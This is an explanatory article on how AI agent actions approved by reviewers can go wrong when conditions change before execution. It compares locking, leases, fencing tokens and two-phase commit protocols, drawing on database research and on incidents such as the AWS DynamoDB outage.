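# Locking conditions or re-checking them between approval and action

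## The gap between approval and action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, query services and change things as well as write text. Many organisations have a person or another program approve an agent's consequential actions before they run. The conditions that justified an action may change between its approval and its execution. Engineers have two broad ways of dealing with this. They can lock the conditions until the action finishes, or they can let them change and check them again just before the action runs.

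Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's cloud account. At 10:00 it finds a storage volume (a virtual disk) that isn't attached to any machine, and it proposes deleting the volume to save money. At noon, another team attaches the volume to a new server and starts writing data to it. A reviewer approves the proposal at 13:50, and the deletion runs at 14:00. The team loses its data even though the agent read the account correctly and the reviewer approved a sensible proposal.

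The *approval* is the reviewer's decision, made at 13:50, that the deletion may go ahead. The reviewer relied on facts from 10:00, when someone last checked the volume. The *gap* that matters runs from that check until the action takes effect. Here it lasts four hours, although only ten minutes pass between the reviewer's click and the deletion.

A *premise* is a condition that must still be true for the approved action to be justified. For deleting a volume, the obvious premise is that no machine is using it. Others are less likely to appear on a proposal form, such as that nobody plans to restore old records from the volume next week, or that the agent still has authority to delete things in this account. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same sense and distinguishes premises from evidence, which is the values the agent actually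 saw. The evidence that the volume had no attachment at 10:00 is still accurate, even though the premise became false at noon.

An approval or plan is *stale* when at least one of its premises has become false. By that definition, the deletion plan went stale at noon, and the approval was already stale when the reviewer gave it. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any reading that is no longer current. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses this looser sense in its title. If a colleague had only relabelled the volume at noon, the agent's reading would have been stale in the looser sense, but the deletion would have been as justified as before.

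In database terminology, a *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that takes effect as a whole or not at all, and a *read set* is everything that an agent or transaction read and may have relied on. For the volume, the read set could include its status, its labels, the list of backups, some billing records and a wiki page about naming disks. Databases routinely handle small versions of the volume problem by putting the check and the deletion into a single transaction that lasts milliseconds. An agent's work may spread over several databases, outside services, documents and long pauses, and Lyu and colleagues consider it neither practical nor sufficient to hold one transaction open across all of that.

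How much this gap matters depends on whether someone can repair the damage. An *irreversible action* is one that no later action can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a volume that has no backup. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, criticises several standard agent benchmarks for counting a payment or deletion as correct if it satisfies the task, even if the information behind it later proves stale. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible and that 73% apparently had a human involved in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and it often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, burdensome precautions for irreversible actions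 would affect only a small part of what agents do.

### Time of check to time of use

Security engineers call the fault "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between and invalidate the check. In the textbook attack, a program with administrator rights checks that a user may write to a certain file, and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user swaps the file for a link to a file the user may not write to, and the program writes to that one instead.

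The definition doesn't require an attacker, though. MITRE mentions attackers to explain when the weakness matters for security, but ordinary changes are enough to cause it.

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 shows how a check can go out of date before the action it approved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes programs called Enactors, which apply plans for the network addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in force. On the night of October 19, one Enactor made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. While it kept retrying, another Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor did not repeat its check, and it overwrote the new plan at the main regional address with its old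 one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service in that region. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for almost three hours, and knock-on failures in other services lasted into the next afternoon.

Each individual update in that system was a proper transaction. The check sat outside it.

Research on the same fault in AI agents is recent. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of it. Its definition covers changes made between two of an agent's steps by an adversary or any "external process". The study examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that each need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call reads something that a later call assumes has not changed. This count shows where the fault could occur, but how often approvals actually go stale depends on how quickly the things they rely on change.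 Still, it suggests that the pattern is common in everyday work and not limited to disk deletion. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) could place only two papers in this category.

### Three parts of the gap and two answers

The four hours in the volume example consist of the agent's own work, the wait for approval, and the action itself. Suppose the agent spends twenty minutes after its reading looking through backups and writing the proposal. The proposal then waits for approval from 10:20 to 13:50. The deletion job takes the last ten minutes to queue, start and finish.

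A *lock* is a system-enforced rule that stops others from changing something until the holder releases it. To protect the deletion, the lock has to cover the whole gap, starting before the agent reads the volume's state. MITRE likewise advises locking a file before checking it. If the agent waited until 13:50 to take the lock, the other team's server would already be attached, and the lock would preserve the volume in the wrong state. The lock also has to last through the wait for approval, which is by far the longest part of the gap and a time when no work gets done.

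A *re-check* tests the premises again just before the action, so the test is equally fresh whether the proposal sat in the queue for five minutes or five days. A long wait makes the test more likely to fail, in which case the agent repeats its twenty minutes of work and the new proposal goes back into the reviewer's queue. The re-check can't catch a change during the action time. If someone attaches the volume after the test and before the deletion, the data is still lost. Cutting that interval to a few milliseconds makes the accident rarer but doesn't rule it out.

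In the example, the lock blocks every attachment for four hours. The other team's request fails at noon, and they wait or find another disk. If the reviewer had rejected the proposal at 13:50, that team would have waited for nothing. With the re-check, the noon attachment succeeds. The system checks the volume again at 14:00 and doesn't delete it because it is now attached, so some of the agent's and reviewer's work is wasted.

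A lock can keep a condition true even when the action is no longer a good idea. The agent wanted to delete the volume because nobody seemed to need it. Refusing the attachment keeps "no machine is using this volume" true, but the attempt to attach it was the best evidence all day that somebody did need it. This objection is much weaker for a condition such as "this account holds enough money for the payment", because there the condition itself is what everyone cares about.

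### Why AI agents lengthen the gap

Conventional software usually acts almost immediately after reading, but an agent reasons first. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this a temporal asymmetry because the model reasons for seconds or minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Reasoning therefore takes up nearly all of the time in which something can go wrong.

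Anthropic found that in real use its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds without interruption. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. For most tasks at that time, then, the agent's own work took much less time than a reviewer's lunch break. Experienced users let Claude Code act without manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers. Those sessions have no wait for a reviewer, but the gap still includes the time the agent spends working and carrying out the action.

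Agents also read widely. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of several agents working on the same systems, describes agents that search entire code repositories and list everything in a cluster before they act. A large read set makes both locking and re-checking harder, because there is more to lock and more that may have changed by the time of the re-check, most of it irrelevant.

A model works from its context, the running text of instructions, tool results and its own earlier output. New material is added at the end without replacing the old, so the 10:00 result showing the volume as unattached is still there, unchanged, at 14:00. CoAgent points out that the agent goes on reasoning from the old value unless something prompts it to read the value again or tells it about the change.

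An agent can know the time and still fail to allow for this. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested agents with conversations about appointments. In each, the user books one, such as a medical check-up, comes back one or four months after its date, and asks how to spend the evening. The agents could consult a clock and mostly did, but in 42 of 92 cases where they had consulted it, they treated the appointment as upcoming. Of 346 answers with visible reasoning, 120 made this mistake, and in 116 of those the model noted that the date had passed, then told the user to prepare for the appointment anyway.

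Error rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 cases, but its successor V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21, so the weakness is not inherent in language models. The conversations were synthetic and all in Chinese. The most effective fix was to have the surrounding software make the comparison. When it stated outright that the date had passed, no model made the error. For the storage volume, this supports using a program to look up the attachment at 14:00 and act on the result, rather than instructing the agent to remember that things may have changed.

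In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) compared models with human judges on when an agent should look something up again instead of trusting an earlier result. None of the models tested scored above 65% agreement, where guessing would score 50%. *ContractBench* (2026) tested models with tool results that expire. Frontier models did not reliably respect the limits, and bigger models were not consistently better.

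### When agents change things for each other

In the volume example, people made the change at noon. When several agents share the same files, the agents make such changes themselves, and quickly. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents. Agent A reads a file, `utils.py`, which contains a function called `f_A`, and starts writing a new program that calls it. Meanwhile, Agent B tidies `utils.py` and renames the function `func_A`. Agent A finishes and saves its program, which then fails with an import error because `utils.py` no longer contains a function called `f_A`.

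Both agents did their jobs properly. A's plan assumed that `utils.py` defines `f_A`, which stopped being true while A was thinking. No reviewer was involved, so the gap consists almost entirely of the agent's own work. The error shows up the first time anyone runs the program and takes a minute to fix, whereas a mistakenly deleted volume is harder to notice and to restore.

Yang and colleagues call this a stale read, and list three related hazards that people tend to blame on poor communication between agents. In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file and change different parts, and whoever saves last overwrites the other's change. In a stale correction, one agent announces a plan and another corrects it, but a third has already started on the original. A reviewer who withdraws an approval at 13:59 may face the same problem. In a mismatch between messages and actions, an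 agent acts on a message describing a situation that someone else's action has already changed.

Their argument rests more on the fit between these stories and known database faults than on new measurements. They do cite an audit that attributed 36.9% of failures in multi-agent systems to misalignment between agents, and they trace that category to stale reads and inconsistent state. The category also includes other failures, so the figure doesn't measure how common stale reads are.

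A run that Lyu and colleagues recorded for CoAgent shows that the fault occurs on real systems. One agent had to find and repair all the services in a cluster that were running a faulty software image. Another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The repairing agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the image before the repair. Within about eight seconds the cluster had three repaired services and a new copy running the faulty image, and both agents then reported success. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each one its own objects to change would not have prevented the fault.

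Yang and colleagues think better models would not solve the problem, because with enough agents some conflict becomes almost certain however good each one is. CoAgent relies more on the model, using it to judge whether a change matters, but the software still tells it that a change has occurred. In the cluster, the copying agent could not have known that a repair was coming a few seconds later, no matter how intelligent it was.

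Yang and colleagues do not favor either locking conditions or re-checking them. A lock held while a model reasons keeps everyone else waiting for minutes, while a failed check at the end wastes minutes of reasoning. Which is worse depends on how many agents need the same thing, how the task divides up, and how much is lost by waiting compared with starting again.

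## State locks, leases and fencing tokens

Database designers worked out most of the rules of locking in the 1970s. There are two basic kinds of lock. Any number of transactions can hold a *shared lock* on a record at the same time, which lets them all read it and stops anyone changing it. A transaction needs an *exclusive lock* to write to a record, and only one transaction can hold it at a time. An agent needs a shared lock to keep its reading of the storage volume accurate, and an exclusive lock to delete the volume. Programmers seldom have to request locks for small jobs. Most commands in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, take suitable locks automatically. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* covers the locks an application can request itself.

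### Two-phase locking

A transaction can lock everything it touches and still do damage if it lets go too early. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, showed this with two tiny transactions and two records, A and B, which must always be equal. One transaction adds 100 to each record, and the other doubles each. If both records start at 50, running the adder first gives 300 in each, and running the doubler first gives 200 in each. Either result is fine. Without locks, the steps can also mix:

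| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| Adder adds 100 to A | 150 | 50 |
| Doubler doubles A | 300 | 50 |
| Doubler doubles B | 300 | 100 |
| Adder adds 100 to B | 300 | 200 |

If the adder locks A, changes it, unlocks it, and only then locks B, the doubler can still run from start to finish after A is unlocked and before B is locked. The records then end up at 300 and 200 again, even though the adder and the doubler locked each record before using it.

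*Two-phase locking* prevents this by barring a transaction from taking any new lock once it has released one. The adder must therefore lock B before it releases A. The doubler can start on A as soon as the adder releases it, but has to wait for B, and both records end at 300.

To prove that this always works, we can put the transactions in order of when each first releases a lock. If one transaction uses a record after another has changed it, the earlier one must have released that record before the later one locked it. The later one was still taking locks at that point, so it had not yet released any. Every dependency therefore runs forward in the order, and the outcome is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. Eswaran and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any transaction that breaks the rule can produce an inconsistent result when combined with some transaction that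 obeys it.

An approval workflow can break the rule without anyone noticing. Say the agent locks the volume while reading it, releases the lock so that nobody has to wait for the reviewer, and locks the volume again at 14:00 to delete it. The agent holds a lock every time it touches the volume, but the noon attachment happens between the two locks. To follow the rule, the agent has to hold the first lock until 14:00.

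### Deadlock

Holding one lock while asking for another can cause a *deadlock*, in which each agent waits indefinitely for the other to release its lock. For example, one agent may have locked the volume and need the list of its backups, while another has locked the list and needs the volume. Eswaran and colleagues resolve this by having one transaction take the lock from the other, which then has to undo its work and start again.

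PostgreSQL detects deadlocks automatically and aborts one of the transactions involved, though users can't easily predict which. *Deadlock Detection*, a set of notes on PostgreSQL's source code, explains that when a transaction has waited for one second (the default), the database builds a graph of which transactions are waiting for which others and searches it for a loop. Some transactions in the loop may be waiting only because of their place in a queue, not because another transaction holds the lock they want. If reordering a queue breaks the loop, the database doesn't need to abort anything. Otherwise it aborts one of the transactions.

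Deadlocks would not arise if everyone took locks in the same fixed order, such as a volume before its backups. That requires knowing in advance what a job will need. In 1976, Eswaran and colleagues thought this was usually impossible for database programs, and it is harder for an agent that decides what to read next as it works. Aborting an agent to break a deadlock also loses more than aborting a database transaction, where the database can undo a few milliseconds of its own writes. The agent may lose twenty minutes of reasoning, and aborting it can't undo an email it has already sent.

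### Locking things that do not exist yet

The premise "no machine is using this volume" is awkward to lock because it concerns an attachment that doesn't exist. Suppose the cloud provider keeps a table with one row per attachment. At 10:00 the table has no row for this volume, so the agent has nothing to lock. Locking the volume's own record won't necessarily stop somebody from adding a row to the attachment table.

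Eswaran and colleagues named such missing records *phantoms*. In their example, a transaction locks every bank account in the town of Napa, adds up the balances, and compares the sum with a recorded total for the town. Before the first transaction reads the total, a second one opens a new Napa account and adds its deposit to the total. The sum and the total then differ, even though the first transaction locked every Napa account that existed when it looked.

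Their solution is a *predicate lock*, which covers every record that fits a description, including ones that don't exist yet. The bank's transaction locks "all accounts located in Napa", and the agent locks "all attachments of this volume". Anyone who tries to create a matching record has to wait, just as they would to change an existing one.

The database then has to work out whether two descriptions overlap, and no algorithm can always do this for arbitrary descriptions. Eswaran and colleagues therefore allowed only simple comparisons, such as "balance less than 500", joined by "and", "or" and "not". That makes the test easy, but it can make transactions wait unnecessarily. A transaction changing Napa accounts conflicts with one reading all balances above 500, because a Napa account with a balance of 501 could exist, even if none does. When a condition doesn't fit the simple form, the transaction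 has to lock a broader one that does.

*Granularity of Locks and Degrees of Consistency in a Shared Data Base* (Gray, Lorie and colleagues, 1976) describes the choice of how much to lock as a trade-off between concurrency and overhead. Small locks let more people work at once, but the system has more of them to manage. An agent that reads a whole cluster before acting would need either thousands of small locks or one large lock that blocks everyone else.

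### What Terraform and Atlantis lock

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud infrastructure to match a written configuration. A user normally runs `terraform plan` to preview the changes and `terraform apply` to make them. Terraform records the servers, disks and other resources it manages in a *state file*.

According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, Terraform locks its state file during any operation that could write to it and stops if it can't get the lock. Users can disable locking with a flag, though HashiCorp advises against it. Some storage options for the state file don't support locking. With Amazon's S3 storage service, locking is off unless the team turns it on.

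Even when state locking is on, it protects Terraform's record of the infrastructure, not the infrastructure itself. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* shows how the infrastructure can change without the record changing. The reader creates a server with Terraform, then uses Amazon's command-line tool to replace the server's firewall rules. Amazon accepts the change, and Terraform detects it only at the next plan or apply. Unless the user intervenes, Terraform then tries to restore the old rules, and HashiCorp warns that this sort of correction can unintentionally destroy or recreate resources. No Terraform operation was running during the manual change, so the state wasn't locked, but a lock wouldn't have prevented the change because Amazon's tool doesn't go through Terraform's state file.

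The state lock also leaves the reviewer's wait uncovered when planning and applying are separate commands. It lasts for one operation, so someone else can change the infrastructure through Terraform between a plan and its approval. (Terraform has a different safeguard for this, which is to refuse a saved plan if the state has changed since.)

Atlantis, a tool that runs Terraform from pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging), holds its lock for longer. According to Atlantis' *Locking*, running a plan locks the project until someone merges or closes the pull request or discards the plan. The lock covers one directory and one Terraform workspace, so people can still work on the rest of the repository. Anyone who tries to plan a change to the same project from another pull request gets an error with a link to the pull request holding the lock.

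Atlantis gives two reasons for locking. First, without a lock, other users would review plans that become invalid as soon as the first one is applied. Second, Atlantis applies a change before merging it, because applying sometimes fails and the author can then fix it in the same pull request. Between applying and merging, the main branch no longer matches the real infrastructure, and somebody planning from it could undo the change.

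This covers the wait for approval, but it can keep a project locked for longer than necessary. If an author opens a pull request, runs a plan and goes on holiday, the project stays locked until a colleague closes the request or discards the plan. Discarding the plan releases the lock, and the author then has to run a new plan before applying anything. This rule is sensible because the project may have changed while it was unlocked.

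If the machine running Terraform crashes, the lock stays behind and someone may have to remove it with the `force-unlock` command. HashiCorp tells people to use the command only on their own locks, and only when automatic unlocking has failed, because removing someone else's lock could allow two writers at once. The command requires the lock's ID, which prevents a user from removing a newer lock by mistake but doesn't show whether the holder is still running. HashiCorp's *Recover state from backup overview* recommends finding out why the lock got stuck before removing it. *Recovering from State Disasters*, from Terraform's open-source offshoot OpenTofu, is stricter and tells users to be "completely certain" what happened to the process. Removing the lock doesn't change the infrastructure, so any changes the crashed process left unfinished stay unfinished.

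### Leases

Using `force-unlock` requires someone to be available and to judge correctly that the lock is no longer needed. A *lease* avoids this because it is a lock that expires after a set time. Some deployment tools use leases to handle forgetfulness as much as crashes. Cloud Posse's *Deployment Locking* describes locks that expire "even if someone forgets to unlock them".

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea to let computers keep local copies of files from a central server without using outdated ones. Suppose a workstation fetches a program and gets a ten-second lease on it. Five seconds later, it can run its copy without checking with the server, because the server won't let anyone change the original during the lease without the workstation's consent. If an administrator tries to install a new version, the server requests consent from each leaseholder. If one has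 crashed, the server waits for its lease to expire, which takes at most ten seconds. With a lease like this on the storage volume, the provider could ask the agent at noon whether it still needed the volume to stay unattached, instead of refusing the other team outright.

Short leases limit the delay after a crash, but the holder has to renew them more often. Gray and Cheriton calculated the trade-off from a recording of one computer rebuilding a large program. A ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies current to 10% of what checking at every use would need. The server's total traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. They treated checking at every use as a lease of zero length, which puts re-checking and locking at opposite ends of one scale.

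Renewal also allows a short lease to cover a long wait. Chubby, Google's lock service, was built for locks that last hours or days. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains that the holder's software keeps its session alive by repeatedly extending it, by default for 12 seconds at a time. A program could therefore hold the volume for four hours, yet the lock would be freed within seconds if the program crashed. Renewal doesn't help if the holder forgets to release the lock, because the program may keep renewing all weekend.

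The two sides have to agree roughly on the time. The holder can't safely use the whole lease, because some of it passes before the news arrives and the clocks may run differently. Gray and Cheriton give the usable time as

*t*<sub>holder</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>server</sub> − *d* − *ε*),

where *d* is the delay before the holder receives the lease and *ε* is an allowance for disagreement between clocks. With a delay of half a second and an allowance of one second, a 30-second lease gives the holder 28.5 seconds. If the server's clock runs too fast or the holder's too slow, by more than the allowance, the holder may go on relying on a lease that the server has already ended. Errors in the other direction only cause extra renewals.

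### A paused holder and a late write

Accurate clocks don't help if a lease holder stops running. Kleppmann (2016), a distributed-systems researcher, described how a program can take a lease, freeze, and then keep acting on the lease after it has expired. Many programming languages occasionally halt a program to reclaim memory, and Kleppmann cites halts of several minutes. The network can also delay a request, and in one incident at GitHub it held messages up for about 90 seconds.

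Two agents might edit the same settings file using 30-second leases. That length is realistic, since *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide to locking with the data store Redis, gives 10 to 30 seconds as common values. With each lease, the lock service hands out a *fencing token*, a number that goes up every time.

| Second | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the lease with token 33 and reads the file | |
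| 5 | Checks that 25 seconds remain, then freezes for 40 seconds | |
| 30 | Lease expires | |
| 32 | | Takes the lease with token 34 and reads the file |
| 38 | | Writes its changes |
| 45 | Wakes up and writes its own version | |

Without the tokens, A's write at second 45 overwrites B's changes. A checked its lease before writing but froze between the check and the write, and more checks by A can't rule that out. The delayed program in Amazon's DynamoDB outage failed in much the same way.

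Each agent sends its token number with its write. The storage accepts B's write at second 38 and records the number 34. When A's write arrives with the lower number 33, the storage rejects it. This works even if A hasn't detected that it froze and has no accurate clock.

Timing still matters if only writes carry tokens. Suppose A wakes at second 35 instead, when B has read the file but not yet written to it. The storage hasn't received token 34, so it accepts A's write, and three seconds later B overwrites it with changes based on the older version. Kleppmann advises enforcing tokens on all access to the resource. If B's read at second 32 also carries its token and the storage records it, the storage rejects A's older token from then on.

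Google was using this technique ten years earlier. A lock holder in Chubby can ask for a *sequencer*, a short piece of text containing the lock's name, whether it is shared or exclusive, and a number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder sends the sequencer with its requests to a server, such as a file server, which should reject a request if the sequencer is out of date. Burrows reckoned that adding a lock and such a number to an existing system took only two statements and one extra parameter: a statement to take the lock, a parameter to carry the number with each write, and an "if" statement in the file server to reject a number that is too low.

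Some servers at Google could not check sequencers, so Chubby also had a cruder method, which Burrows called imperfect. When a holder crashed or lost contact, Chubby kept the lock unavailable for up to a minute before giving it to anyone else. In the example above, a full minute's delay would keep B out until second 90, so A's late write at second 45 would do no harm. But if A froze for 100 seconds, the delay would be too short.

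### The reply from the author of Redis

Kleppmann's post criticized Redlock, a method for acquiring a lock from a majority of a group of Redis servers, typically five. Redlock labels each lock with a random value, which can't serve as a fencing token because it doesn't increase with each new lock. Redlock also relies on the servers' clocks. If one server's clock jumps forward, that server may release its lock early, which can allow a second client to reach a majority while the first still operates as if it holds the lock.

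Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and writes as antirez, replied the next day. antirez (2016) agreed that Redis should use a type of clock that can't jump, but rejected most of the other criticisms. His main objection was that people need a strong lock when they have no other control over the resource. If the storage can detect and reject a late write, he argued, it can resolve conflicting writes itself, and a weak lock that usually prevents wasted work is enough. He added that many resources can't check anything, for example when a lock protects a call to an outside service or a machine that moves physical objects.

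He also argued that random values can do the same job. An agent first writes its value into the resource, and later saves its changes only if that value is still there. In the timeline, B replaces A's value at second 32, so A's write at second 45 fails. But if A freezes before it has marked the file, it can later resume, overwrite B's mark and make B's write fail, even though B holds the valid lease. The file stays consistent, but the wrong agent gets to save its changes, which a rising number would have prevented.

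Kleppmann conceded that antirez's reply made some good points but stood by his conclusions. The two disagree less about paused lock holders than their tone suggests. antirez accepted that a client can freeze after last checking the clock and then act too late, and said that every lock with an expiry time has this problem. Valkey, an open-source descendant of Redis, also limits its guarantee to a fixed window after the client takes the lock. Both men proposed remedies in which the storage checks a condition at the time of each write.

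So a fencing token is a re-check that the target carries out as part of the action. antirez is right that the lock then mostly saves agents from doing work that the storage will later refuse. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage, and calls for tokens only for the second purpose. But if the target can't check a token, as with ordinary email, a lease only makes a late action less likely. An agent that freezes just before sending an email will still send it when it resumes, even if the lease has expired.

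### Who has to go through the lock

The storage check is also limited to comparing two numbers, so it can't detect whether the original reason for the action still holds. Suppose the agent takes a lease on the volume with token 33, and the other team attaches the volume through a route that doesn't use leases. No one has received token 34, so 33 is still the highest number, and the deletion goes ahead.

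Chubby has this limit by design. Its locks are *advisory*, meaning that a lock on a file stops others from taking the same lock but not from changing the file. Burrows gives several reasons for not making them compulsory. Most of the things that needed protection lived in other services, which Google would have had to modify extensively, and administrators sometimes needed to access a locked file to find a fault. Cloud Posse similarly describes its deployment locks as meant for coordination, not security.

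Even a lock that blocks people may not cover every way of changing what is locked. On GitLab, a platform for hosting code, only the person who locked a file can edit it on the project's main branch, but others can still edit it on other branches. Updating a personal copy of a project from the original can also overwrite locked files in the copy.

Databases avoid most of this because every change to a record has to go through the database. For the volume, the equivalent would be a lock inside the cloud provider's own system that blocks the attachment whether the request comes from Terraform, the command line or a person clicking a button. The agent can't lock premises that no such system controls, such as whether a colleague intends to restore some old records next week.

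## Two-phase commit and temporary reservations

Booking a trip changes records at several companies, and none of them can lock the others' records. An agent may find a flight, a hotel room and a hire car, get approval for the whole trip, and book the flight and room before discovering that the car is no longer available. To avoid this, each company has to guarantee its part before any of them makes a final booking.

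*Two-phase commit* is a protocol in which several systems first promise that they can carry out a change, and then either all carry it out or all drop it. One program, the *coordinator*, collects the promises and decides whether the change goes ahead. In the trip example, the coordinator could be a travel agency's server. In practice the protocol mostly connects databases inside one organisation, but the trip makes it easier to see what each participant gives up.

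### Four messages and a log

*Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) sets out which records each side must write and when. R\* was an experimental IBM database spread over several sites. Some of its log records are *forced*, meaning the program waits until the record is on disk before it continues.

| Message | Record forced to disk first | Who can still back out afterwards |
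|---|---|---|
| Coordinator asks each company to prepare | None | Everyone |
| Each company votes yes | "Prepare", listing its exclusive locks | The coordinator, and any company that hasn't voted |
| Coordinator orders each company to commit | "Commit" | Nobody |
| Each company acknowledges the order | "Commit" | Nobody |

Until it votes, the airline can cancel its part for any reason, including a timeout. Once it has voted yes, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision. The coordinator can still cancel the trip until its own commit record is on disk. Writing that record commits the trip, and the agency can then tell the traveller that it is booked, even if the commit order hasn't reached the hotel yet. When all the acknowledgements are in, the coordinator records that the transaction has ended and discards its other data on it.

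If the hotel is full, it votes no, releases its locks and discards the request without waiting for the coordinator's decision, because a single no vote cancels the trip. The coordinator then tells the other two to undo their parts.

The hotel must write its prepare record before it votes yes. If it voted first and crashed before writing the record, it would restart, find an unfinished booking with no sign of a vote, and undo it, even though the coordinator might already have committed the trip. Likewise, a company must write the decision to disk before acknowledging it, so that it never needs to ask again and the coordinator can safely forget the decision.

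If the coordinator crashes before deciding, it restarts with no record of the trip. When the hotel's system queries the outcome, the coordinator replies with an abort. Mohan and colleagues made this a rule called *presumed abort*, under which a missing record always means that the transaction failed. Aborted transactions then need no acknowledgements and no forced abort records.

### When the coordinator disappears

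Now suppose that all three companies have voted yes, but the agency's server, the coordinator, fails before telling the hotel the outcome. If the coordinator had already committed and told the airline, releasing the room would leave the traveller with a flight but no room. If it had aborted, completing the booking would charge the traveller for a room on a cancelled trip. The hotel is *in doubt* and has to keep the room locked until it learns the decision.

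The hotel could ask the other companies. If the airline has received the decision, the hotel can follow it, and if the car company hasn't voted yet, they can all agree to abort. But if all three have voted yes and none has heard back, asking doesn't help, because the coordinator may have written its commit record and informed the traveller just before it failed. Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, describes a case where the coordinator and one participant crash, and that participant may have been the only one to receive the order to commit. The surviving participant has to wait, with its locks in place, for one of the others to recover.

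Skeen worked out exactly when a protocol can avoid this. For each state that a participant can be in, one lists the states that the others could be in at the same moment. The survivors can always finish without the crashed sites if and only if two conditions hold:

- No state's list contains both "committed" and "aborted".
- No state's list contains "committed" unless being in that state already proves that everyone voted yes.

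The wait after a yes vote violates both conditions. Skeen adds a round of messages between the vote and the final order. In this round, the coordinator tells everyone that the vote was unanimous and waits for their replies. If the coordinator fails before the hotel receives this message, nobody can have committed, so the survivors can abort. If the hotel has already received it, nobody can have aborted, so they can commit. One survivor takes over as coordinator, brings the others to its own state in case it crashes too, and then announces the result.

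For the trip, this adds six messages, two per company. Skeen considered the overhead substantial and suggested running the longer version at only a few of the sites. The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the network never fails and reliably reports which sites have crashed. Suppose the airline and the hotel learn that the vote was unanimous, but the car company loses its connection just before that message arrives. Each side concludes that the other has crashed. The airline and the hotel commit and the car company aborts, so the traveller has a flight and a room but no car.

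### Replicating the coordinator

Gray and Lamport (2004) objected in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* that earlier non-blocking protocols usually let a new coordinator take over but gave no complete, proven method for doing so. For example, a standard textbook didn't explain what a participant should do if two machines both claimed to be the coordinator.

Paxos Commit stores the votes on several machines. It needs 2*F* + 1 machines to survive *F* failures, so three are enough to survive one. A vote counts once a majority has recorded it. If the hotel's vote seems to be missing, a leader can try to record an abort on the hotel's behalf, but it first has to check what a majority of the machines have recorded. If a majority may already have recorded a yes vote, the leader has to keep it. Two leaders acting at the same time may delay each other, but they can't reach different decisions.

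Paxos Commit adds modest overhead to two-phase commit. With *N* participants on separate machines, two-phase commit takes 3*N* − 1 messages, not counting acknowledgements, and Paxos Commit takes (*N* + 1)(*F* + 3) − 4. For the trip, protection against one failure raises the count from 8 to 12. The participants still wait for the same number of consecutive disk writes. With *F* = 0, there is a single recording machine, and the protocol reduces to two-phase commit.

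A replicated coordinator can still stall if most of its machines are unreachable. It also doesn't help when a hotel's database crashes after voting, because the room stays locked until that database comes back. Google's Spanner database therefore replicates the participants too and runs the classic two-phase protocol between the replicated groups, as *Consus* (2016) describes. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) often prefers this arrangement to a third phase.

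By contrast, Mohan and colleagues had thought that elaborate protection against rare failures didn't justify the extra work in every normal transaction, because the commit protocol takes up so little of a transaction's time that a coordinator will seldom fail during it. Gray and Lamport answered that on modern local networks messages add little overhead compared with disk writes. Gray and Lamport's case is stronger where a blocked record holds up many other users, but both groups assume that the coordinator decides as soon as it has received the votes.

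### Transactions left prepared

In PostgreSQL, `PREPARE TRANSACTION` is the equivalent of a yes vote. After that, the transaction can only be committed or rolled back. PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions* describes the prepared state as meant to last a very short time, and the consultancy CYBERTEC puts the normal limit at a split second.

PostgreSQL's manual page *PREPARE TRANSACTION* advises against leaving transactions prepared for long. They keep all their locks and prevent the database from reclaiming storage taken up by outdated versions of records. In extreme cases, the database may shut itself down to avoid running out of the numbers it uses to identify transactions. Restarting doesn't clear the problem because, according to CYBERTEC's *max_prepared_transactions*, a prepared transaction survives a crash and still holds its locks afterwards. PostgreSQL advises keeping the feature switched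 off unless there is a separate transaction manager that finishes prepared transactions promptly.

X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991), the industry standard known as XA, allows for cases where an operator can't wait any longer for the coordinator. A participant that has voted yes can then make a *heuristic* decision, committing or undoing its part on its own, and may release its locks. This can leave the participants with different outcomes. Even if its decision matches the coordinator's, the participant must report whether it committed, undid its work or did some of each, and must not discard its record until the coordinator allows it.

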